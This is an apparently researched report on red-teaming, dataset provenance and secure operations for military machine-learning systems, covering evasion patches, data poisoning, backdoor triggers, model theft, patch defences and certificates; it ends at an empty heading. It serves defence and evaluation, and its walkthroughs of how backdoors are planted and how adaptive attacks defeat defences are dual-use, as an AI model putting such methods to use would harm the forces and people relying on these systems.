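# Red-Teaming, Dataset Provenance and Secure Model Operations in Military Machine Learning

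## How military machine-learning systems are built and attacked

Machine learning makes software from examples. Developers collect pictures, recordings or texts, usually labelled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a program until its answers match. Armed forces use the resulting programs, called models, to find vehicles in drone video, propose targets and draft documents. An enemy can hack the computer running a model, as with ordinary software, but can also change what the sensor films, plant false examples in the data, or tamper with the tools that turn the data into a model.

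Three safeguards address these attacks. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Provenance, also called lineage, is the record of where data or a model came from, who handled it and what they changed. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, covers the tools and procedures used to train, store, release, monitor and update models. Secure MLOps means running them so that nobody can introduce an unapproved dataset, file or update. How much each safeguard can protect a system depends on how the system works and where an attacker can reach it.

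### Detectors, decision-support systems and language models

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around things in an image and labels each with a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Ukraine trains detectors on footage from its war with Russia. Its training platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds more than 5 million annotated frames (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*), most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian battle-management system. Once developers have checked a model's accuracy, it can go into the controls of aerial, ground or maritime drones, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The Ukrainian defence ministry has claimed that systems trained on the data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify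 about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The Record repeats these figures, but they come from the ministry's description of its own product.

A decision-support system merges many data sources and proposes assessments, priorities or targets to a human. The US Department of Defense uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Palantir demonstrations in which Maven takes in more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. Its object detectors outline possible targets in yellow and friendly forces in blue, and another component suggests which weapon to send. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The department's AI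 chief credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. Palantir says that humans select and approve every target, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), but the rate of some 340 targets a day raises doubts about how closely anyone can examine each proposal. The system is also spreading to US allies. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for it in November 2026.

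Defence networks also host language models, which generate text. The Department of Defense offers versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on its GenAI.mil platform, which had drawn more than 1.7 million users by August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The platform is only for unclassified work, and the department is developing separate tools for classified networks and combat. Maven itself used Anthropic's language model Claude, according to the Reuters report that Newsmax carried in March 2026. One system can therefore contain detectors, a language model and the software that merges their outputs, each from a different supplier.

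### A vehicle detector from collection to retraining

Suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone to mark tanks, trucks and guns in its own video, using an onboard chip. The system would go through much the same stages as other trained models. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists these stages as data curation and labelling, preprocessing, model development, deployment and operation.

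The first stage is collection, in which drone crews film vehicles in different seasons and light and send the video over radio links and networks to a store. In Ukraine, the organisation that built DELTA also built the training platform, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, and this keeps the path from camera to dataset fairly short. An army with less footage of its own will fill the gaps with public images. An attacker can alter files on the way or in the store, upload doctored pictures to a public collection, or, without any hacking, park a decoy where the drones will film it.

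People then label the frames, drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) points out that the finished detector's accuracy depends directly on this work. With millions of frames to label, an army may well hire contractors or have an older model propose boxes for a person to correct. A bribed annotator or a compromised labelling tool could label enemy rocket launchers as lorries. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker who cannot alter the labels supplies images that annotators label correctly but that still distort what the model learns.

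Training turns the labelled frames into a detector. The detector contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which the training algorithm changes step by step to reduce errors. Developers often start with a base model that somebody else trained on general images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on military images. An attacker could therefore target the base model, the open-source code libraries or the computers that run the training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes hidden behaviours in base models that survive when developers fine-tune the last few layers on clean data.

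A well-placed set of poisoned frames in a shared dataset could affect many products at once. Fakti.bg reports that about 30 Ukrainian companies already build on the Avengers archive and that up to 12 British ones are to join them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, describes another shared platform and a plan to put computer vision on every drone at the front. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the raw data. That makes theft harder, but it presumably also stops them from searching the whole archive for tampering.

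At release, engineers test the detector on images that they kept out of training, shrink it to fit the drone's chip and load the file onto the fleet. An attacker who can swap the file after testing but before it reaches the drone bypasses all the earlier checks. The European Defence Agency warns that developers will overestimate the detector's accuracy if the test images come from the same sources as the training images. Poisoned data from a shared source may also be in both sets.

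In the field, the attacker controls much of what the camera films. Vehicle crews can add paint, nets or printed panels, jam the radio link, or shoot the drone down and take it apart. Most drones of this type still need a human to confirm a target before a strike, according to Fakti.bg, though both Russia and Ukraine have used small numbers that do not. The head of one company that trained a combat model on the Avengers data claims a false-signal rate below 5%, but that figure is for performance in training and doesn't measure how the model performs when someone is trying to fool it.

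A deployed model loses accuracy when vehicles change, snow falls or crews weld new armour onto their tanks, because the incoming video no longer resembles the training frames. Engineers call this drift and correct for it by collecting new footage and retraining the model, either at a central station or on the machine itself, where there is less human supervision. What the enemy shows the drones may therefore become training data within weeks. NIST describes the same problem in factories, where engineers retrain attack-detection software to keep up with normal changes in the plant. An attacker can feed the software corrupted sensor signals during retraining so that it later accepts a real attack as normal.

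### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model theft

An evasion attack targets a finished model through its inputs. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes what reaches it. The change may be an adversarial perturbation, a deliberate and often small alteration of the input that makes the model give a wrong output. It may also be camouflage or an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern placed in the scene. To state the attack exactly, let $x$ be an image, $y$ the correct answer, and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

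$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The attacker tries to make the model as wrong as possible while keeping the size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, within a budget $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on fixed images, whereas the attacker adjusts the image to raise the same loss with $\theta$ fixed. For a digital perturbation, the budget might limit each pixel's change to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. For a patch, it limits the area, and the attacker can put anything inside that area.

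Small changes to an image can be enough to mislead a model because their effects add up across many pixels. A simple linear model multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. If an attacker raises or lowers each value by $\varepsilon$, whichever does more damage, the total changes by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. A colour frame of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values, so shifts that no person would notice can add up to a large change in the total. Real detectors are more complex, but they show a similar sensitivity.

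An enemy facing a drone has a harder job than the formula suggests, because nobody on the ground can edit the drone's video pixel by pixel. The pattern must still work when distance, angle, light and camera quality change. A detector also proposes many overlapping boxes at different scales, and the attacker has to defeat all the relevant ones. NIST gives this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than models that assign one label to a whole image. Video also helps the defender, because one misread frame may do no harm if the next frame is read correctly.

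Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisoned examples, and $C$ the inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail. The problem then has two levels:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{B}} \sum_{(x,y)\in C} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big).$$

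The right-hand part describes ordinary training, in which the developers find the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest loss on all their data, including the poison. In the left-hand part, the attacker picks the poison so that the trained model does badly on $C$. The set $\mathcal{B}$ contains the poison that the attacker can use without being caught, for instance at most 500 frames, all with correct labels. Solving the problem exactly would mean retraining the model for every candidate set of poison, so attackers take shortcuts, such as choosing the poison on a stand-in model and hoping it also works on the real one.

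How visible the attack is depends on $C$. If $C$ covers everything, the detector gets worse overall, and routine accuracy tests will usually reveal the attack. If $C$ contains only one type of air-defence vehicle, average accuracy barely changes.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase, is present. In the formula, $C$ becomes the set of images that contain the trigger, and the attacker also wants the model to work normally on all others. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and the model learned to connect the patch with the false label. Everyday objects can also be triggers, and NIST cites work that used sunglasses and earrings against face recognition. For the drone, the trigger might be a tarpaulin of a certain colour on a tank's roof.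 An ordinary accuracy test will miss the backdoor unless the test set happens to include images of such a tarpaulin.

Backdoor and evasion attacks can look the same from the air, since both may put an odd pattern on a vehicle. An evasion pattern exploits an accidental weakness left by training, so the attacker must compute it to suit the model. A backdoor trigger can be nearly any shape, because the attacker has trained the model to respond to it. This requires access to the training data and later to the scene. Attackers can also plant a backdoor by altering the code or the parameters directly. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor but probably leaves the detector about as open to evasion as it was.

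Model theft means obtaining a working copy of a model, which an attacker can do by sending it inputs and training an imitation on its answers. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats this as an underestimated threat to networked military systems, where many platforms share the same AI services, and challenges defences that assume all queries come from a single client. The attacker can then use the copy to practise evasion in private. Models can also leak their training data. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) warns that an enemy could query a model to learn about capabilities, vulnerabilities and operational plans.

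### Threat models and levels of access

Whether each of these attacks is possible depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. NIST sorts the goals into disrupting a system's availability, corrupting its outputs and extracting private information. For the drone, these could mean flooding the operator with false alarms, hiding one class of vehicle, or finding out where the training footage came from.

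An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of a model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Many attackers fall somewhere between, for example knowing the type of model but not its parameters. A tank crew under the drone has less than black-box access as researchers usually define it, because the crew never sees the detection boxes on the operator's screen and can only guess whether the model detected it from whether shells follow. Its army's laboratory can do better by designing a pattern that fools a similar model and then using it against the real one. The two models may be quite close if both sides started from the same public base model.

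*Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) noted that most demonstrations of these attacks had taken place in laboratories where the researchers controlled the data and could look inside the model. It was published when DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched SABER, its programme for red-teaming such systems in the field. White-box tests, which give the attacker full knowledge of the model, are still useful because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should hold against a weaker one. For the same reason, adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, make better tests. A filter's success against last year's patches is weak evidence that it will stop an enemy who can buy the filter and design new patches to evade it.

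### What sets the military case apart

An army has to plan for attacks by a state with laboratories, spies and years to prepare, while a civilian company mostly worries about criminals and pranksters. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) takes this as a premise, stating that in a military setting "one must assume an advanced adversary". Such an enemy can combine methods, for example by jamming the operator's link while its vehicles carry adversarial patches. It can also place poisoned images in public collections long before any war.

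Military training data is both scarce and secret. There are few good labelled examples of an enemy's newest equipment, so developers may turn to open datasets or to models trained on other data, which a patient attacker would target. Secrecy also creates problems for the defending side. Ukraine anonymises its footage and delays its release to protect soldiers still fighting, so its partners train on slightly out-of-date footage. The Department of Defense cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, one of its officials told the conference that Harper covered, and secure computing is expensive. Outside researchers, who find many of the flaws in civilian models, cannot examine military models and data that are kept secret.

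The enemy can also capture the equipment that a model runs on. A company that runs its model in its own data centre can keep the file away from customers, but a drone carries the file over enemy lines and may be lost there. A captured drone can expose the model's architecture and weights, which allows the enemy to mount white-box attacks. If the whole fleet runs the same model, one captured drone can expose the model that all the others use. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can slow the enemy down, but they may not prevent extraction, because the drone has to decrypt the model to use it.

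Weak communications make all of this worse. The drone works in a contested environment, where an enemy is jamming, deceiving, hacking or attacking the forces that use it. Livingstone writes that the British defence ministry has asked companies for technology that keeps working when communications degrade or satellite navigation fails. But while the link is down, headquarters cannot watch, correct or update a drone working alone, and people cannot review its decisions. Shaza Arif, in *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), an essay for the Australian defence site The Forge, counts a human in the loop among the main protections but concedes that it sacrifices some of the speed armies want from these systems. She also recommends using independent types of sensor, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the rest. That advice seems sound for Maven, which has many sources, but harder to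 follow on a cheap drone with a single camera.

### Which stages the safeguards cover

Each safeguard reaches some stages of the drone detector's life better than others.

| Stage | What an attacker could touch | Red-teaming | Provenance | Secure MLOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Filmed scenes, radio links, stores, public datasets | Little, unless testers stage deceptions | Source of each file and later changes | Access to the stores |
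| Labelling | Annotators, labelling tools | Trial insertions of false labels | Who labelled each frame | Access to the tools, logs |
| Training | Base model, code, computers | Tests on the resulting model | Origin of data and base model | Isolated, repeatable training |
| Release | Model file, test set, signing keys | Attacks before approval | Link from the file back to its data | Signing and approval |
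| Field use | Filmed scenes, radio links, the drone itself | Weaknesses found in advance | Almost nothing | Monitoring and updates while links hold |
| Retraining | New footage, labels, update channel | Fresh tests of each version | Source of the new footage | Approval and reversal of updates |

Red-teaming, provenance records and secure operations give the most coverage during training and release, where the army owns the buildings and the computers. They give less at the stages before and after. At collection, provenance can show which drone filmed a field and when. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes, so it can show that nobody edited the video afterwards. Neither check can show whether a tank in the video is real or a plywood decoy. A staged scene produces an authentic file with a clean history, and annotators who mistake the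 decoy for a tank will label it as one. Red-teamers could try such deceptions on their own side's collectors, but they cannot check every field that the enemy has arranged. The same weakness returns each time the model is retrained.

The army may have learned from red-teaming how badly a drone's detector fails against a given adversarial patch, and it can use MLOps to send a new model to drones that remain in contact. But a drone that has lost its link to jamming has only the safeguards that engineers built in before take-off. Once the enemy has captured a drone, the army cannot take back the copy of the model inside. It can only replace the model on the rest of its fleet and hope that the new version does not share the old one's weaknesses.

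## Testing a model against perturbations in the laboratory

Laboratory testers can give an attacker the model's parameters, its training images and almost unlimited attempts, so a laboratory test is a simple way to find out that a detector is easy to fool. Field tests are needed to find out whether a vehicle crew could fool it in a war.

### A test from threat model to retest

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that find cars in overhead images, a civilian task close to that of the reconnaissance drone. Their test followed the steps common to most laboratory tests.

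Testers begin by defining the threat model. In this case, the attacker wants the detector to miss one car and may only stick a printed patch on its roof, and the same patch must work in every image. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker two levels of knowledge. In a transfer attack, the attacker has the public model that the defender started from and similar training images, but knows nothing of the defence. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker also has the finished model and knows how the defence works, as an army might after capturing a drone.

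The next step is to choose attacks that fit the threat model and add a control. Any patch hides part of the roof, so the testers also tried patches of random pixels to see how much covering the roof would impair detection by itself. To measure success, Wang and colleagues recorded the average confidence score that the detector gave to the cars, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for reporting an object. They also recorded average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector ranks real cars above everything else.

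The images came from one camera over a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. Before training on this street, a YOLOv3 detector gave the cars an average confidence of 0.83, and the adversarial patch cut this to 0.14. Fine-tuning on the street's images, with simulated weather added, raised the score without a patch to 0.96, but the defence-aware patch still reduced it to 0.14. Testing only on clean images would have shown a clear improvement without revealing that an attacker who knew about the defence could still lower the detector's confidence as far as before.

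The testers then changed the defence and attacked again. Their method, ARMOR, adds random patches to the cars during training and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector learns to rely on the cars themselves. A final training phase mixes the original images back in.

| Training | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | Average precision, defence-aware patch |
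|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Original images mixed back in | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The third row shows why one measure isn't enough. Blacking out the backgrounds more than doubled the confidence under attack, but it also led the detector to report cars all over the background. The first row has the opposite pattern, with very low confidence and high average precision. The detector still ranked the patched cars above almost everything else in the street, so an operator who suspected an attack could have recovered many of them by lowering the threshold. On a battlefield full of wrecks and sheds, a lower threshold would probably cause many more false alarms.

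Wang and colleagues also varied the attack on the finished detector. Their original defence-aware attack started from the transfer patch. When they started from a random pattern instead, the average confidence fell from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the reporting threshold. Testing only the first attack would have made the defence look better than it was.

Testers can repeat the cycle for as long as they have time. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds against the YOLOv10 detector, with new patches designed against each hardened version. Later patches did more damage than the first. Later detectors resisted patches better than earlier versions did, but they recovered only part of their original performance against patches from a further round.

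### How attacks find perturbations

An attacker with white-box access can use the same mathematics that trained the model. For a given image, software calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. These values make up the gradient. The attacker changes the image in small steps along the gradient, trimming the total change back to the budget after each step. The method is fast because one calculation gives a direction for all 1.2 million values in the drone's frame. But the search can get stuck, so a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists.

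An attacker without the parameters can estimate the direction by sending the model many slightly different images and watching how its scores change, but this takes far more attempts. The method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) therefore works within a fixed number of queries, concentrates them on promising positions in the image and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. Such attacks need the model's confidence scores, which an enemy laboratory might be able to read from a captured drone that still works.

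A transferred attack is computed on a stand-in model and needs no queries to the target. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks designed for convolutional detectors, which scan an image with small filters, transfer poorly to transformer detectors, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. When Wang and colleagues tried their YOLOv3 patch on a much smaller YOLOv11 detector, the kind that might fit on a drone, the fine-tuned version's confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

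Weak transfer from one stand-in is only limited evidence that a model is safe, though, because the attacker can pick a better stand-in. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports an experiment with 36 image models in which perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transferred much better than those computed on ordinary ones. Adversarially trained models are trained on perturbed images so that they learn to resist them. A tester who uses only ordinary stand-ins may therefore underestimate what an enemy could do with an adversarially trained one.

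### Angles, distances and lighting

A patch that works on a screen may fail in print. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, distance blurs fine detail, and a slanted view distorts the pattern. Attackers prepare for this by optimising the patch over a range $T$ of simulated conditions:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,\delta,t)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $A$ places the patch $\delta$ in image $x$ under conditions $t$, such as angle, size and brightness, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those conditions. Testers have to cover a similar range of conditions, since a dangerous patch can look harmless from one badly chosen viewpoint.

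Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 types of patch against a person detector, photographing them at up to 9 metres, in five light levels and from angles across a half-circle. Without a defence, the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved away, and brighter light also weakened the attacks. The defences did worst within about 30 degrees of a head-on view, where average precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles, so a single average over all angles would have hidden the most useful position for an attacker. Reconnaissance drones operate at much greater distances, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to them.

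For vehicles seen from above, the position of the patch also affects how well it works. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares patches on the vehicle with patches around it. The surrounding patches worked well in digital tests by disturbing the background, whereas those on the vehicle stayed effective in physical tests because they were consistently visible to the camera.

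Wang and colleagues printed their roof patch and found that the digital results held fairly well in physical tests. With the transfer patch on a real car, confidence was 0.01 for the original detector, 0.38 for the fine-tuned one and 0.75 for ARMOR. On motion-blurred images without a patch, however, ARMOR's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector. An army flying shaky drones over mostly unpatched vehicles might reasonably prefer the undefended, fine-tuned detector.

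### Why a defence has to face adaptive attacks

Researchers have been publishing defences for image models, and breaking each other's, for about a decade. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the early history. Carlini and Wagner studied ten methods for detecting perturbed images and showed that attackers who knew about the methods could evade all of them. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 depended on obfuscated gradients, and researchers got around all seven. A later group examined thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and found that adaptive attacks could break every one.

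Obfuscated gradients explain how so many defences passed their developers' own tests. Some defences round off pixel values, add randomness or include another step that disrupts the gradient calculation. A standard attack uses the gradient to search for harmful perturbations, so it fails, and the developers report a robust model even though those perturbations still exist. An attacker who knows about the extra step can replace it with a smooth approximation, or average over the randomness, and the search works again.

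The same thing happened in 2024 to a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It had raised cautious hopes, partly because its gradients looked meaningful to people, which suggested that the model had learned to see somewhat as humans do. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that existing techniques partly broke the defence and that its true robustness was very small. The paper also warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs. An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attack is badly written, and testers need to check which by trying the attack on a model they know to be weak.

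Breaking a defence used to take an expert some effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can break 46 published defences without human help. If AI systems can do so reliably, an enemy could run an adaptive attack on each new defence almost as routinely as a developer runs an accuracy test.

Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than most methods. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as robust in tests so far, but costly for large models and often harmful to accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects poorly against types of attack not used in training, so a detector trained to resist faint digital noise may still miss a car with an adversarial patch on its roof.

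### Recent results for object detectors

In the largest comparison here, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences on 11 detectors. They used 13 attack methods to generate 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Across the detectors, patches cut the average precision for detecting people to about 31%. The best defences raised it to about 76%. One of these, NutNet, uses a generative model to find regions that don't look like normal images. Another, PAD, looks for regions that differ from their surroundings and outlines them with a large segmentation model.

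Results varied widely around these averages. In their worst cases, PAD restored average precision to only 41% and NutNet to only 56%. The defence that located patches best was not the best at restoring detection. An army buying a patch filter should therefore ask how many vehicles the detector finds with the filter running, because the number of patches the filter catches is a poor guide to this.

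Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, a defence that uses a small model to outline patches. PAD held up well, but it took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live drone video. Zheng and colleagues attributed its resistance to a complex model that makes the gradients hard to optimise. This explanation is worrying because, as with earlier defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, the next attacker may find a way around the difficulty. PAD also mistook people for patches in the physical tests, which made the detector miss those people.

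Wang and colleagues' results add to the doubts. PAD left the average confidence in cars at 0.48 against their transfer patch, below the reporting threshold. Their defence-aware patch cut confidence to between 0.14 and 0.30 under every defence except ARMOR, although they had designed it only against the underlying fine-tuned detector and not against PAD. They suggest that the patch was too smooth to stand out, and that construction sites in the picture looked just as odd. A battlefield has plenty of rubble, netting and torn metal that might confuse a filter like PAD in the same way.

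When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their more varied collection of patches, average precision against one patch type missing from the training set rose from 4% to 71%. Another defence improved only from 18% to 22% against the same type. A broad library of patches is therefore worth having, but it can't guarantee protection against new designs.

ARMOR is the most relevant of these defences to a drone, and it also did well on drone video of a car park, with an average confidence of 0.71 under defence-aware attack. But the video showed civilian cars, so the results don't show how ARMOR would perform on tanks under camouflage nets, or on enemy equipment of which few images exist. ARMOR is also new, its developers ran the attacks, and many defences that later failed looked good at this stage.

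### What a robustness certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is a common way to get one for models that assign one label to an image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose that the noise has strength $\sigma$ and that the model gives the winning answer on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. The winning answer then stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

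$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that only a limited share of the votes can change, whatever pattern the attacker picks. In practice the system estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error.

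The protected region is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is strong ($\sigma=0.5$) and 99% of the votes go to one answer, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 1.2 million values in the drone's frame, shifts each value by about a quarter of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. A patch on a roof changes many pixels by a lot, so it is outside the guarantee too.

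When Wang and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, it did poorly even against patches of random pixels, with an average confidence of 0.46. They also consider it impractical for video because it needs thousands of model runs per frame.

A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer is stable, so if the model confidently labels a rocket launcher as a lorry, smoothing may certify the wrong label. The proof also applies to one image at a time, so certificates for a test set don't cover the frames that the drone will film next month. It doesn't protect against decoys, or against poisoned data that taught the model the wrong label. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and points out that an attacker needs only one route that the defence doesn't cover.

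Some certificates cover patch attacks, but they rely on assumptions about the number and maximum size of the patches, which an enemy has no reason to respect. ObjectSeeker, one of the two such methods that Zheng and colleagues tested, also needs exponentially more computation as the number of patches grows. Against a single patch on a YOLOv3 detector, ObjectSeeker restored average precision to 69%, while NutNet, which is uncertified, reached 87%. The buyer has to choose between a proof that holds only under narrow conditions and a higher score that the next adaptive attack may reduce.

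### Test tools and their upkeep

Much of the available software came out of DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme's aim as developing defences against broad categories of attack, since most existing defences worked only against particular attacks. The programme produced Armory, a test bed for repeatable evaluations, and APRICOT, a set of images of physical patches. DARPA (2021) announced the public release of the programme's tools in December 2021. DefenseScoop (2024) reported in March 2024 that GARD would wind down that fiscal year and that some of its tools had gone to the Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

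Armory now looks dormant. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the original code in January 2024 and the last release of its successor in June 2024. Two Six Technologies' *armory-testbed*, the page for the original version, sends outside users to the successor. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes the successor as a simpler package for general users, funded by DARPA and the US Army.

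The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) supplies ready-made attacks and defences. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, it covers evasion, poisoning, model theft and attacks on the privacy of training data. People still download it tens of thousands of times a month, but pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates the latest version, 1.20.1, to July 2025.

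That version has a serious flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* explains that a component that loads models for robustness tests can run code hidden in a malicious model file. An attacker could therefore take over the testing computer by submitting such a file. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) still listed the problem as new in July 2026, two months after the first report. A military laboratory that uses this component should run it on an isolated machine and treat every model file as untrusted.

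NIST's Dioptra is better maintained. It manages experiments and lets testers swap datasets, models, attacks and defences in and out (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*). It left its pre-release stage in July 2024, according to SC Media, and NIST's *Dioptra* lists version 1.1.0 with development continuing. The software saves snapshots and a full history of each experiment, so another team can repeat a test exactly. It verifies users' identities, but controls on what each user may access are still "coming soon", an obvious gap for a laboratory with secret models.

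The Department of Defense has its own collection of testing tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) limits JATIC to testing models, starting with image classifiers and object detectors, and acknowledges that the department's testers lacked experience with AI. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists software that checks datasets for bias and errors, explains which parts of an image influenced a model, and simulates natural disturbances. The list includes no tool for adversarial attacks, so a detector could pass all the listed checks for realistic image degradation without being tested against a deliberate attack.

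A separate JATIC tool, HEART, fills this gap. *Introduction to HEART* describes it as an extension of ART for defence uses that sorts attacks by whether they are physically possible and how much access they need. piwheels' *heart-library* page lists regular releases up to version 0.7.0 in July 2025. Because HEART builds on ART, its users also depend on how well ART's developers maintain their code.

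A May 2025 annex from the European Defence Agency lists tools including ART and CleverHans, another library of attacks, along with commercial products from HiddenLayer, Protopia and Bosch. It also describes safeAI-kit, a toolkit from the German defence consultancy IABG that examines a model's training data, accuracy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty estimates. Most of the kit's methods need only black-box access, which suits an army whose supplier won't hand over the model. However, testing with only black-box access rules out the strongest adaptive attacks, and an enemy who captured a drone would not be limited to black-box access.

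### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose that testers attack the drone's detector 300 times and every attack fails. If each attack has the same chance $p$ of success and the trials are independent, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.00994.$$

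If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

It is easy to count trials as independent when they are not. Three hundred consecutive video frames of a patched truck share an angle, a background and a patch, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. If the frames come from ten flights and each flight succeeds or fails as a whole, the test has ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

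Even if the trials are independent, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible patch designs, of which 999 never work and one always does. Testers who pick a design at random for each trial have a 74% chance of missing the working one in all 300 trials. Their bound of 1% would be correct, since a randomly chosen patch succeeds only 0.1% of the time. But an enemy who finds the working design will print it for every vehicle and succeed every time.

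Random trials estimate the average success rate over a set of attacks, but an enemy will look for the attack with the highest rate. Adaptive attacks are better for finding it because they search for the most effective design instead of sampling. However, a failed search does not put an upper bound on the enemy's success rate in the way that random trials bound the average, since a more skilled attacker might still succeed. A useful test report would therefore give the results of the random trials and the adaptive search separately, and state how long the testers searched and what they knew about the model.

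## Red-teaming a whole system in the field

A laboratory search can show that a harmful patch or perturbation exists. To use one in war, an enemy also has to learn enough about the model to design the attack, get the patch or perturbation in front of the right sensor at the right moment, and get past any other part of the system that might catch the error. Field red-teaming tests these steps together on a complete vehicle or vessel outdoors.

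### Why laboratory results may not carry over

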